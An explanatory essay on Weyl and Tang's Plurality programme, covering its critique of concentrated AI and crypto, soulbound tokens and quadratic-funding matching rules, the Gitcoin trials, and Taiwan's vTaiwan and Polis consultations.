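# Glen Weyl, Audrey Tang and Plurality: democratic technology as an answer to concentrated AI

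## Who the Plurality camp are, and what they object to in AI and in crypto

Plurality is a political and technical programme for building technology that helps different groups cooperate without merging them into one. Its best-known advocates are the economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. In 2024, they and many co-authors published a book of the same name. They object to artificial intelligence (AI) as companies now build it, because they think it centralizes power. They also object to cryptocurrency as it now works, because they think it turns citizens into isolated traders.

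The Plurality camp's main objections are to frontier models in AI and blockchains in crypto. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies and update by common rules, so no bank or company has to hold the master record. Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin run on blockchains, as does "web3", a loose name for services in which users hold money, artworks or voting rights as entries on such a ledger.

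### The people and their ties

Weyl earned a doctorate in economics at Princeton in 2008 and then worked at Harvard and the University of Chicago, according to the Foresight Institute's *RadicalxChange* page. In 2018 he and the law professor Eric Posner published *Radical Markets*, which proposes repairing capitalism and democracy with better-designed markets. CAS SEE, a research centre in Croatia, lists its main proposals. Quadratic voting lets people express how strongly they feel as well as which side they support. A new property tax, based on values that owners declare themselves, would make monopolies harder to form. "Data as labour" would have companies pay people for their data at collectively bargained rates.

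Weyl's thinking then changed, as Vitalik Buterin describes in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell* (2024). Buterin founded Ethereum, a blockchain that hosts much of web3. Weyl's older work began from economic models of individuals pursuing their own ends, while in his newer work, voting rules and markets have to account for the connections between people. In a 2022 essay, Weyl called this outlook pluralism and defined it as a social philosophy that supports both the flourishing of diverse groups and cooperation between them.

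Tang came to the same ideas from software. Tang reports leaving school at 14 to go into business and being a leader among open-source programmers ten years later. Tang helped create g0v, a Taiwanese community of "civic hackers" who write software for public purposes, and brought live streaming and online consensus-building to the occupation of Taiwan's legislature in 2014. Tang joined the government in 2016, became the first digital minister and moved to an ambassadorial post in 2024.

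Weyl and Tang both have ties to the industries they criticize. Weyl works at Microsoft, a major funder of OpenAI, where he leads a research group called the Plural Technology Collaboratory (company profile, *E. Glen Weyl*). According to an older Microsoft biography, he once led web3 technical strategy in the office of the chief technology officer. Tang advises the Ethereum Foundation on its Plurality initiative. These ties are a reason to check their criticism against the views of people outside the circle, though they do not settle whether it is right. Buterin wrote one of the clearest accounts of the programme, but he is not an outsider, since he contributed to the book and endorses it on its website.

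Buterin also sits with Weyl and Tang on the board of RadicalxChange, the nonprofit that Weyl founded after *Radical Markets*. It has chapters in more than thirty cities and tries out the movement's methods with local partners. In 2026 it brought 172 Sydney residents together to deliberate on housing density. It is also working with a network of more than 500 Indonesian news outlets that want to control AI companies' access to their reporting and charge for it.

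Weyl and Tang used a similar process for *Plurality*. They wrote it in public on GitHub, a site where programmers share and revise code, and gave up the copyright. Dozens of people contributed, according to the project's *Description and Summaries*, and the emphasis differs from chapter to chapter.

### Pressure from two sides

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that free societies live in a "narrow corridor" between social collapse and authoritarian rule. In *Plurality*'s chapter *A Widening Gulf*, Weyl, Tang and their co-authors argue that information technology is squeezing this corridor from both sides.

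They put "anti-social" technologies, chiefly social media, cryptography and parts of finance, on the side of collapse. They write that social media leave users more isolated on average and may add to polarization. Flexible online work helps people who fit badly into ordinary jobs, but it tends to make work less secure because unions and labour law have not adapted to it. Crypto assets do not fit existing financial rules, which leaves wide room for speculation, fraud and tax evasion. Weyl and Buterin took the case against crypto finance further in the 2022 paper "Decentralized Society". The last worry in the chapter is that a fragmented society will cope badly with climate change, engineered pathogens or an AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

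The authors admit that some of this evidence is thin, and they accept common complaints "even when they are imperfectly supported by the available evidence". One of the studies they cite on polarization found that it had not grown faster among the groups of Americans who use the internet most. Whether a tool that weakens central control harms democracy also depends a good deal on who holds that control. In a counterexample given in a note to the chapter, young Nigerians in the #EndSARS protests of 2020 used social media and cryptocurrency to challenge the state.

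The "centralizing" technologies press from the other side, and here AI is the main example. Weyl, Tang and their co-authors trace four routes.

- Socially, digital technology has made far more information about people available, but only organizations with privileged data and a lot of capital can make sense of it at scale. AI models improve as their owners add more of both. Countries that let a few actors pool data and capital therefore seem to pull ahead, and other countries feel pressure to copy them.
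- Legally, AI has outrun the rules on copyright, privacy and discrimination. The decisions that those rules used to govern pass to engineers, who mostly work for profit-seeking companies or the defence sector and come from similar backgrounds.
- Economically, information technology since the mid-1980s has tended to replace workers, above all the less educated, instead of making them more productive. Income has moved from labour to the owners of capital, and firms' market power has grown.
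- Geopolitically, AI makes censorship and mass surveillance easier for governments. Concentrated industries also give an authoritarian ruler fewer things to seize.

The social route is the most specific to frontier models because it is based on how those models improve, whereas the economic route is based mostly on decades of older software and industrial robots.

Weyl and Tang blame governments as well as technology companies. They point out that most rich democracies have cut public research spending as a share of the economy, have been slow to use new technology in government and have left digital public spaces to private owners. OpenAI founders Sam Altman and Elon Musk say they first asked for government money and turned to private investors only after repeated refusals. Meanwhile, venture capitalists invested heavily in AI and web3. Weyl and Tang see these as investment choices that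 voters and governments could make differently.

### Three futures

To describe the choice, the authors borrow three ideologies from the computer game *Civilization VI* and shorten two of the names.

| Future | What it promises, in the authors' telling | Whom or what they place there |
|---|---|---|
| Technocracy ("Synthetic Technocracy" in the game) | AI makes goods abundant. A small group controls it, guards against its dangers and shares the gains, usually through a universal basic income. | Sam Altman, Reid Hoffman, OpenAI, DeepMind, Jack Ma, China's national AI plan, the philosopher Nick Bostrom |
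| Libertarianism ("Corporate Libertarianism") | Cryptography and networks replace collective politics, and individuals deal with each other in free markets. | Peter Thiel, Curtis Yarvin, Balaji Srinivasan, much of the Bitcoin and web3 world |
| Plurality ("Digital Democracy") | Digital tools let large and varied populations deliberate, decide and build things together. | Taiwan and Estonia; in fiction, *Star Trek* and Ursula Le Guin |

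As Buterin explains, Weyl sees a different risk in each of Plurality's rivals. Libertarianism risks conflict because nobody can coordinate, technocracy risks authoritarian rule, and democracy in its present form risks stagnation, which would make it lose out to the other two. Because Weyl also criticises present-day democracy, Plurality is more than a defence of existing institutions.

"Technocracy" and "Libertarianism" are the authors' labels, and the people they describe might not accept them. Srinivasan, for example, divides the world into a liberal establishment, the Chinese Communist Party and the individualists around Bitcoin. The Technocracy group is especially mixed. It includes companies racing to build powerful AI and a philosopher known for warning about it, and the authors find milder versions of the same outlook in newspaper columnists such as Ezra Klein. According to the authors,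 these people all expect machines to exceed human abilities in general and are willing to let a few institutions manage the result. Calling that one ideology makes sense only if control by a few is the main problem, whatever their motives, and that is the point in dispute.

### The case against "actually existing AI"

The camp's argument about AI is older than the book. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) set it out a year before ChatGPT. Its seven authors included Weyl and the Harvard political philosopher Danielle Allen, and three of them had Microsoft affiliations. They objected to "actually existing AI", meaning the field as the largest companies fund and direct it. They thought the danger was its aim of exceeding human abilities as fast as possible, not its techniques, many of which they considered useful.

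They found three commitments behind that aim. The first is competition with people. Researchers measure progress by whether a machine matches a human at a task, so they build substitutes for workers where they might have built tools for them. A note in the paper explains that when a machine is far worse or far better than people at a task, improving it displaces few workers and does good. Near the human level, a small improvement displaces many workers and adds little output. Trying to match people at one skill after another therefore directs research to where it is least productive. The paper's example of a better choice was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Computers were already better than people at that job, and the results help medical researchers.

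Siddarth and colleagues also object to autonomy. They argue that intelligence belongs to groups and cultures more than to single minds, so a machine that does without people gives up most of what makes intelligence work. Centralization follows from the other two. A laboratory that wins credit for what its machine does alone has reason to spend as much as possible on the machine and involve as few people as possible. The paper's example is Microsoft's $1 billion investment, through OpenAI, in the language model GPT-3, which about 150 staff developed. The paper estimates that this was roughly as much capital per employee as the Soviet state planning agency directed in 1975.

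An obvious objection is that capitalism is to blame and AI is only its instrument. The authors reply that companies often don't even maximize profit. They maximize clicks and time spent, which are easy to count but are poor guides to a customer's long-term value. The authors attribute this habit to AI's way of turning every problem into a number to optimize. Their reply may explain bad recommendation systems, but it is less convincing for frontier models, because a company can invest heavily in those simply because bigger models sell.

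In *The Real Dangers of Generative AI*, Allen and Weyl (2024) updated the argument for systems that produce text, images and sound. They named two perils, collapse and singularity.

Collapse means that a democracy loses its basic functions. One is identifying citizens, which governments do by checking what a person is (a fingerprint), knows (a password) or has (a passport). Allen and Weyl expect generative models to make documents and voices easy to fake, and to work out people's secrets from scraps of public information. Opposition groups would find it harder to organize in private. Citizens who each receive their own stream of tailored content would have fewer shared facts to argue about.

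"Singularity" is the futurist Ray Kurzweil's word for the point at which technology outruns human control. Allen and Weyl give it a second meaning, the concentration of economic and political power. They argue that it makes little difference to a free society whether the single will in charge belongs to a machine, a company or a state. They compare OpenAI with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The budgets were similar after adjusting for inflation, but the Manhattan Project employed more than a thousand times as many people. It also had one limited goal, and the government wound it up once that goal was met, whereas OpenAI's goal was to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

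The two perils are hard to address together. Strictly controlling AI, or slowing it down, would protect against collapse, but it would concentrate power in whoever holds that control and could let authoritarian states take the technical lead. Releasing advanced models freely would spread power, but it would also give everyone the means to deceive. An authoritarian government faces an easier problem because it fears only disorder. This dilemma is a good reason to look for another way to develop AI, though it doesn't show that one exists.

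### Did the promised gains fail to arrive?

Much of this case assumes that the usual path in AI brings poor economic returns. In 2021 Siddarth and colleagues wrote that it "consistently fails to deliver on its promise of prosperity". Weyl and Tang make the same point about information technology as a whole, using US data on total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. It grew about twice as fast between the 1920s and the 1970s as it did before or afterwards. They link the slowdown to findings by Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo, who found that for four decades after 1947, new technology created tasks for workers about as fast as it took tasks away. After 1987 it took tasks away slightly faster than before and created new ones much more slowly.

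These figures are weak evidence about today's AI. The productivity series in the 2021 paper stops in 2010 and the series on tasks in 2017, and Siddarth and colleagues note that the automation of those years did not use the tools that people now call AI. The paper argues by analogy that this wave of automation will disappoint because an earlier one did.

The 2021 paper by Siddarth and colleagues has aged badly as a forecast of what AI could do. They expected the race to match human abilities to produce brittle technology. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* covers the fight among mathematicians that followed. Conover's *AI may have solved one of math's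 biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used thousands of AI agents. This could lend some support to the 2021 claim that intelligence is collective, although the collective consisted largely of machines run by one company.

The sceptics have a stronger case on economic gains. Kovac, in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, reports that practical uses of the proof may be years away, if they come at all. Software gives a better test, because programmers took up AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary. Bottlenecks between writing code and releasing a product are holding output back, and the researchers expect better AI to ease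 these too. The wider economy may already be starting to gain. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, at first found no trace of AI in national statistics, but by March 2026 he saw signs of it in revised figures. The complaint that the gains had not arrived was reasonable when the book came out, but it is now a complaint that they are arriving slowly.

How much AI yields matters for the rest of the programme. A country gives up almost nothing by moving money from frontier models to tools for cooperation if AI yields little, but if AI yields a lot, Weyl and Tang have to argue that spreading power is worth the loss. The economics of near-human machines also needs re-examining. AlphaFold surpassed people at a narrow task, whereas a system that surpasses them at programming competes with a large profession, and keeps competing even when it is far ahead.

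The worry about concentrated power does not depend on AI being weak. Korinek and Vipra, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, cite a 2024 estimate by Acemoglu that generative AI will add only 0.07% a year to growth over a decade. They remark that, if so, its effect on market concentration will be a footnote in economic history. Acemoglu was also an author of *How AI Fails Us*, and two of that paper's charges are in tension, because a technology with trivial economic effects is unlikely to create overwhelming economic power. A mediocre system can still replace workers, and a government can still use it to censor, but the largest fortunes and the most control over other people's work would come from AI that performs as its builders hope.

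In *AI's Real Dangers For Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) share the concern and predict that AI may add to the concentration of wealth and power until only the facade of democracy is left. Tang (2026), in *Reframing Impact*, argues that distributing computing power will not prevent this on its own. If a country owns its servers but companies in Silicon Valley or authorities in Beijing control the model and the rules for its use, Tang sees a new form of colonialism, in which the servers are terminals for someone else's system.

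## The 2022 paper "Decentralized Society": identity, voting and AI built on relationships

Before Tang complained about AI servers, Ohlhaver, Weyl and Buterin made a similar complaint about crypto. In *Decentralized Society* (2022), they argued that web3 had spread out its record-keeping but not control. Puja Ohlhaver worked at the time for Flashbots, a blockchain research company. The paper has had more than 82,000 downloads on SSRN, a site where academics share their work.

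### What web3 leaves out

A blockchain can record that an account holds a coin or a digital artwork and later sells it. In 2022 web3 had no common way to record that the account's owner went to a certain university, rents a flat or belongs to a club, because nobody can sell those things. Ohlhaver and colleagues think this gap pushes web3 back towards relying on centralized companies. Digital artists rely on Twitter and the marketplace OpenSea to show that a work is theirs. Many users leave the secret keys to their accounts with exchanges such as Coinbase. Decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), online groups that vote through a blockchain, often check social media profiles to see whether voters are real people.

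The gap also limits lending. A crypto lender who knows nothing about borrowers has to demand collateral worth more than the loan. Otherwise, as the crypto critic Molly White points out, anonymous users would borrow money and never repay it.

The larger criticism in "Decentralized Society" is of decentralized finance, or DeFi: lending and trading services that run as programs on a blockchain. DeFi prevents any one party from having formal control, but it has no defence against owners who quietly act together. The paper compares this with the stock market, where asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard hold large stakes in rival airlines and so gain if the airlines compete less. In DeFi, it says, the same wealthy holders and venture funds buy into competing services and can vote in all of them. The paper argues by analogy and gives no figures for crypto holdings.

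Networks become more valuable as they grow, but a private owner can hold back that growth. Someone who owns the only road between two cities can charge tolls that take the whole gain from trade. A public owner might neglect the road or run it for the benefit of lobbyists. "Decentralized Society" therefore proposes splitting ownership into the right to use a thing, the right to change it and the right to profit from it, and giving these rights to different groups.

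### Tokens that nobody can sell

The building block of "Decentralized Society" is the soulbound token, a digital record of a membership, credential or commitment that its holder cannot sell or transfer. A university could issue one to each graduate, and an employer could issue one to each member of staff. The issuer may be able to revoke the token. The authors call the account that holds such tokens a "Soul". A Soul does not need a legal name, and a person may have several.

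A lender could look at a borrower's education, work and rental history and then record the loan as another token. The borrower could not hide or transfer that token before repaying. Opening a new account to escape the debt would do the borrower little good, because the new account would have no history to borrow against.

If nobody can transfer these records, losing the key to an account is serious. Some crypto wallets already let a user name several "guardians", a majority of whom can replace a lost key. But guardians may die or fall out with the user, and guardians who know each other could conspire to steal the account. Ohlhaver and colleagues propose community recovery instead. The system would pick a random subset of the user's communities, and members from a large enough majority of those communities would have to confirm the user's identity, for instance in conversation. This would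 also discourage people from selling accounts, since a buyer would know that the seller's friends and colleagues could take the account back.

The scheme protects people with many ties better than people with few. It is also hard to start, as the authors acknowledge, because recovery is safe only once people hold many tokens, and holding them is safe only once recovery works. They propose beginning with tokens that an issuer can cancel and reissue.

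### Counting ties instead of wallets

Soulbound tokens would also give a better measure of how decentralized a system is. One existing measure, Srinivasan's Nakamoto coefficient, counts how many holders would have to join forces to control 51% of a resource. Another, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of everyone's shares. Ten wallets with 10% each score 0.10 on this index, which looks decentralized, but if one fund secretly owns five of them, the true score is 0.30. An exchange may also keep thousands of customers' coins in one wallet, which makes ownership look more concentrated than it is.

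Even a perfect list of owners would miss friendships, shared directors and common investors. The paper includes a photograph of a conference panel whose members together ran 90% of the computing power behind Bitcoin. The authors propose first limiting votes to accounts with enough tokens to look like distinct people, then partly pooling the votes of accounts that share many memberships. Finally, they would compare ties across the whole system, including who votes together and who runs the computers. They leave open which formula would do this best.

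### Fake voters and real friends

The missing identities do the most damage in voting. In a sybil attack, one actor poses as many people to gain votes or money. Quadratic voting, which Weyl helped to develop, is especially vulnerable. In its usual blockchain form, an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens, so 10,000 tokens give 100 votes. An attacker who splits those tokens evenly across 100 accounts gets 10 votes from each, or 1,000 in all.

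Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, calculated the cost of such an attack by replaying 50 past proposals at five large DAOs under different voting rules. At the exchange Uniswap, matching all the votes cast would take about $303 million if each token carried one vote, but only about $75,000 under quadratic voting. Across the five DAOs, quadratic voting made capture between 1,172 and 4,039 times cheaper. The simulation assumes that honest voters would not turn out in greater numbers to resist, but the gap is so large that capture would still be cheaper under quadratic voting even if many more did. Quadratic voting is meant to restrain the rich, but it helps them if extra identities are nearly free, as Weyl and the mathematician Steven Lalley warned when they set out the theory.

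Checking identities does not solve the whole problem, because real people can still collude. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) gives the simplest case. Two voters have 100 tokens each and care about different projects. If each spends every token on their own favourite, each project gets 10 votes, the square root of 100. If both split their tokens evenly between the two projects, each project gets twice the square root of 50, or about 14 votes.

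Ohlhaver and colleagues treat collusion and ordinary friendship as the same mathematical problem. They propose a correlation discount, which gives less weight to support from people who share affiliations than to support from unconnected people. They reason that agreement among strangers is better evidence that a project is good for everyone, because people in one group may share a bias or an interest.

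### The arithmetic of matching

They work this out for quadratic funding, a matching rule under which many small gifts attract far more public money than one large gift of the same total. The rule adds up the square roots of the gifts, squares the sum and subtracts the total given. The result is the match, which organizers scale to fit the money available. The rule addresses an old problem in economics, that people give too little to things that benefit everyone because each donor considers only their own benefit. The match makes up the shortfall exactly if donors are selfish and act separately.

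Suppose that three strangers give 4 units each to a project. The match is (2 + 2 + 2)² − 12 = 24. One person who gave all 12 would get no match. (An example in the main text of the paper has ten people who give $1 between them and attract $99. By the authors' own formula they would attract $9.)

If two of the three are co-workers, the paper's "cluster match" adds their gifts together before taking the square root, as if they were one donor. The match falls to (√8 + 2)² − 12, or about 11.3. If all three were co-workers, the match would be zero. When a donor belongs to several groups, the cluster match divides their gift among those groups. An alternative, the "offset match", keeps the donors separate and gives each one a weight that falls as their ties to the others increase.

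Both rules depend on information about who belongs to which group. An attacker who used 10 fake accounts to give 100 each to their own project would get the original 1,000 back, plus a match of (10 × 10)² − 1,000 = 9,000 under the simple rule. The cluster match would pay nothing if the accounts were identified as one group, but the full 9,000 if they were treated as unrelated.

"Pairwise matching", which Buterin proposed in 2019, needs no list of memberships. It calculates a match for each pair of donors and discounts it more heavily as the pair's joint giving grows. If two donors give x and y to a project, their match is 2M√(xy) ÷ (M + S), where S is the sum of √(xy) over all the projects they both support and M is a number the organizers choose. With M = 5, each pair of fake accounts gets 2 × 5 × 100 ÷ 105, or about 9.5. Ten accounts make 45 pairs, so the attacker gets about 429. Larger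 gifts would not help much, because the total cannot exceed 450.

| Case | Simple match | Cluster match | Pairwise match, M = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strangers give 4 each | 24 | 24 | 13.3 |
| The same, but two are co-workers | 24 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Ten fake accounts give 100 each | 9,000 | 0 if recognized, 9,000 if not | 429 |

Pairwise matching also cuts the three honest strangers' match almost in half, because it treats any joint giving as a sign of coordination. A higher M would reduce this loss but also raise the limit on what an attacker can take.

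### Plural intelligence

The paper applies the same ideas to the data that AI learns from. Language models such as GPT-3, then the best known, learn from text written by millions of people. Most of those people do not know they contributed, and they have no say in the result and no share in the profits. Weyl had already argued that companies should pay for data as they pay for labour. "Decentralized Society" adds a way to track who is owed what.

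Contributors would hold soulbound tokens that carry rights over their data. They could pool the data in cooperatives and decide together, perhaps by quadratic vote, who may use it and on what terms. A hospital's patients, for example, might let researchers train a model on their records in return for a share of any discoveries. A company that wanted the data would have to negotiate. It could see from the tokens which groups were missing from its data and offer those groups more.

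The authors call the resulting models plural intelligences. They expect there to be many such models because no builder would own the data outright. A cooperative could license the same records to several competing companies, and each might build a different model under different conditions. Each model would also come with a record of the communities it came from, so users could see where it was likely to be biased.

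"Decentralized Society" proposes combining AI with prediction markets, which pay people for what they know. But a standard market reduces everyone's beliefs to one price and rewards gamblers. The paper instead suggests a contract in which each person chooses an amount X, pays X²/2 whether or not an event happens, and receives X if it does. Someone who puts the probability at p expects to gain pX − X²/2, which is greatest when X equals p. A person who thinks rain has a 60% chance therefore chooses 0.6, which reveals that belief. Organizers could then see which kinds of people had been right about which questions and give their views more weight.

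This is the least developed part of the paper, which gives formulas for matching donations but none for dividing a model's income among millions of contributors. A cooperative's bargaining power also depends on having data that a company cannot get elsewhere. Patients with a rare disease may have such data, but people who write public web pages mostly do not, unless the law gives them a right to refuse.

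### Exposure, cheating and exclusion

"Decentralized Society" raises several objections to its own scheme. One is that anyone can read a public blockchain, so publishing every token would reveal too much for many uses. A person could instead store the data privately and put only a coded fingerprint of it on the blockchain. Zero-knowledge proofs go further by letting someone prove a statement, such as being a Canadian citizen over 18, without revealing anything else.

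In one variant, the proof convinces only its intended reader. Amma proves to Bob that either she holds a certain token or she has Bob's secret key. Bob knows he did not write the proof himself, so he concludes that she holds the token. If he shows the proof to someone else, they cannot rule out that Bob made it.

The correlation discount conflicts with privacy because it depends on information about people's ties. "Decentralized Society" therefore rejects systems in which each person alone decides what to disclose, and argues that some records, such as unpaid debts, should be visible even against the holder's will. It favors shared control, in which the members of a group decide together what information leaves it. A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center warns that generative AI may make it much harder to keep information within the group it was meant for.

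People could also cheat. A dishonest conference could sell proof of attendance, and someone who bought enough of these tokens could make a fake account look like a person with a full social life. Real people could turn down tokens from their own groups to avoid the discount. "Decentralized Society" first argues that members have opposing incentives, since they want tokens to gain influence inside a group but want to be without them in wider votes. It admits that it would be naive to expect these incentives to cancel out, and suggests further defences, including rewards for whistleblowers and secret ballots that prevent voters from proving to a briber how they voted. It also recommends starting with churches, workplaces and other groups whose members meet often and would notice an impostor. Even so, it calls cheating one of the most important problems for future research.

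The third danger is exclusion. Lenders could use the records to refuse whole neighbourhoods automatically, governments to restrict migration, and violent groups to find victims. "Decentralized Society" argues that banks and platforms already discriminate by methods nobody can inspect, and that open rules are easier to challenge. The authors ask only that their system be "acceptably non-dystopian" and better than the alternatives. Openness is a weak defence for people the records would harm, since seeing a rule does not give them the power to change it. The authors also accept that DeFi carries less risk of social control in the near term because it has no identity records.

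### Trials at Gitcoin

The matching formulas got a practical test at Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that uses quadratic funding to support open-source software. Before that, Miller, Weyl and Erichsen found faults in all three discounted rules from "Decentralized Society". Their 2023 paper, *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, reports that the cluster and pairwise matches fail its definition of collusion resistance, and that under the offset match a donation can fail to increase a project's funding at all. It proposes a successor, "connection-oriented cluster match".

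*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) describes what happened when Gitcoin adopted this approach in late 2023. The first version mathematically guaranteed a limit on how fast a group could increase its match by giving more. But Gitcoin's donors had so many links that the rule discounted every gift, and good and bad projects ended up with similar sums. The second version gave up the guarantee. For each pair of groups, it multiplies the gifts from people who are only in the first by the gifts from people who are only in the second, and adds the square root of the result to the project's match. A project therefore needs support from both groups.

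The designers still needed a list of groups. They looked at existing blockchain records of event attendance and membership, which are similar to soulbound tokens. Only about 20% of Gitcoin's donors had published any, although few groups of people are more familiar with blockchains. The designers instead used the donations themselves, treating everyone who gave to a project as a group, so the best-tested correlation discount works without soulbound tokens.

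Organizers could choose the old rule, the new one or a blend. By the time of the 2025 paper, 32 of 38 rounds had used the new rule or the blend, distributing about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. In interviews with eight volunteer organizers, six complained that ordinary quadratic funding rewarded the most popular projects too heavily, and all eight thought the new rule allocated money better. Four worried that the new rule gave people less reason to take part, because a small gift no longer guaranteed a larger match. One pointed out that it penalizes donors who independently reach the same good judgement.

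In computer simulations with 25 donors, the new rule also produced more total benefit than the old one. The simulated donors cared about each other's welfare, which is the condition the rule was built to handle. Weyl helped design the rule, and one of the authors worked part-time at Gitcoin during the project. The study shows that organizers liked the rule and kept using it, but it does not measure whether the money went to more useful software.

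Results from other rounds have the same limit. When the crowdfunding platform Giveth used the rule in 2024, 58 of 75 projects received more than they would have under ordinary quadratic funding and 15 received less, according to Giveth's *GIV-Earth Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024). So the rule spreads money more widely, which is good only if the most popular projects would get too much under ordinary quadratic funding.

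Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) shows how much still depends on identity checks. In October 2025, the project Recon ranked fifth in its round by donations but 28th by matching funds. The organizers told its co-founder that only nine of its donations, worth about $150, had passed the checks, so most of its support was excluded before the correlation discount applied. Four of the nine came from people who had given to nothing else, so the discount reduced their effect further.

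The sums in that round and a sister round were small, with $300,000 in matching money for $36,657 in donations from 1,286 people, according to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*. Gitcoin closed its Grants Lab in mid-2025, according to its 2026 budget request, and was down to two full-time staff as it planned its next round. Quadratic funding is now one of several methods it uses. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues, says Ethereum's public goods funding programmes, including Gitcoin's, have distributed more than $150 million. It lists whose preferences should count, and how to combine them, among the problems still unsolved after six years of experiments.

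### Proving that someone is a person

The main rival to soulbound tokens is proof of personhood, which aims to give every human exactly one digital identity. The best-known version, World ID, uses biometric data. By June 2025 it had passed 10 million users, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says pluralistic ZK digital IDs are the 'best realistic solution'*. Ohlhaver and colleagues objected in 2022 that such a system cannot distinguish experts from newcomers, and that an attacker could pay people who had not yet registered to sign up and vote as instructed.

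In 2025, Buterin argued that limiting each person to one identity creates risks even with zero-knowledge proofs, as Biometric Update's *Ethereum co-founder warns of privacy risks* reports. Such a limit makes it hard to keep separate accounts for work, family and politics, a separation that the 2022 paper had called potentially healthy. Buterin prefers "pluralistic identity", in which people can prove who they are through many sources and no single issuer dominates.

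When a vote controls a large sum, any such system has to make false identities cost more than an attacker could gain. Bennett and colleagues note that attackers can already buy or fabricate credentials for much less than the millions at stake in some DAOs. They recommend combining safeguards, such as requiring a proposal to pass both a quadratic vote and an ordinary vote by token.

AI agents make the problem worse by making false identities cheaper to create. The costs in Bennett and colleagues' model are blockchain fees, but an account that has to pass for a person also needs a believable history of posts, donations and contacts. Producing that history used to take human work, but software agents can now do much of it for thousands of accounts at once. In the model, an attacker's votes under quadratic voting are inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per account, so if each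 false identity becomes 100 times cheaper, the same budget buys ten times as many votes. The 2022 paper recommended starting with groups whose members know each other in person, which are harder to fake, but a global platform whose donors never meet has few such groups.

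## Taiwan as the working example, and how much it shows

Taiwan is the camp's most important example because activists there worked together in person and ministers turned some of their proposals into rules. Gitcoin, by contrast, tested the camp's formulas on donors who mostly never met, and no government had to act on the result. Weyl and Tang offer Taiwan as proof that a democracy can adopt new technology quickly without turning to Technocracy or Libertarianism. *Description and Summaries* credits Taiwan with getting through the pandemic without lockdowns and withstanding a wave of misinformation without takedowns.

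### Building a better government website

In March 2014, students occupied Taiwan's legislature for 24 days to stop a trade agreement with Beijing. In a podcast interview transcribed in Graham's *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More, Steer the Machine*, Tang recalls carrying a 350-metre network cable into the building so that people in the street could watch. Tang thinks talking in groups of ten helped the occupiers converge, while Occupy protests in other countries drifted apart.

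The civic hackers of g0v had already been working together for two years. They took the data from a government website, built a clearer version and published it at the same address with the "o" in "gov" changed to a zero. Programmers call such a copy a "fork". Some forks became more popular than the originals, and a few ministers began to adopt the designs, according to the extracts from *Plurality* in Kramer's *How Taiwan is leading the way in digital democracy*. Outsiders could therefore improve a public service without asking permission, while the state remained responsible for it.

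Another g0v project, Cofacts, takes the same approach to misinformation. Users forward doubtful messages, including ones from private chats, and volunteers write public replies. Users decide which messages to submit and how to judge the replies, so nobody has to remove the messages. Weyl and Tang cite research that found such replies were typically faster than professional fact checkers' and just as accurate.

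After the occupation, government minister Jaclyn Tsai brought a plan for online consultation to a g0v hackathon, as Moats and Tseng recount in *Sorting a Public?*. Volunteers developed it into vTaiwan, a process that combines online and face-to-face discussion, mostly of digital issues.

### How Polis looks for agreement

The best-known part of vTaiwan is Polis, software that groups participants by how they vote on each other's statements and shows which statements win support in every group. Organizers post a question, and participants answer with short statements. Each person sees other people's statements in a partly random order and votes to agree, disagree or pass. Nobody can reply to a statement, which removes the usual way arguments start. Moderators can add their own statements and reword or delete any that are unclear or contain several opinions.

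Polis treats the votes as a table, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis reduces this table to a flat map on which people who vote alike sit close together. K-means clustering then sorts people into groups by assigning each person to the nearest group centre.

Suppose 800 people are in one group and 200 in another. If 95% of the large group and 10% of the small one support a statement, it has 78% support overall. A second statement, supported by 70% of each group, has less support overall but is the better candidate for a consensus. One way to score the statements is to multiply the levels of support in the two groups, which gives 0.095 for the first and 0.49 for the second.

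Polis resembles the correlation discount in that it gives agreement between groups more weight than agreement within one. It finds the groups from the votes, so it doesn't need a list of who belongs to which group. But enough fake accounts voting together could still form a group that blocks a consensus.

### The Uber consultation

In the summer of 2015, vTaiwan asked whether UberX, Uber's service using private cars, should obey the same laws as taxis and rental cars. On the consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, vTaiwan told people to write one view at a time and explained that the aim was not to count heads. A moderator posted the first statements on 30 June, on matters such as insurance and local taxes, and official voting began on 15 July.

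Moats and Tseng report that 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements over the month, or about 27 votes each. Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber* puts the number of participants at 3,000. Polis sorted participants into four groups on the first day, three on the second and two on the third, with one broadly for Uber and the other broadly against. In its reply to the results, Uber noted that 81% of people who had used the service agreed with a statement about its safety, compared with 34% of those who had not. It accepted that it needed to explain its safety measures better and said that most participants wanted suitable new rules.

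The points of agreement helped set the agenda for a live-streamed public meeting on 27 August. The transport ministry later revised several clauses of its regulations to reflect the consensus.

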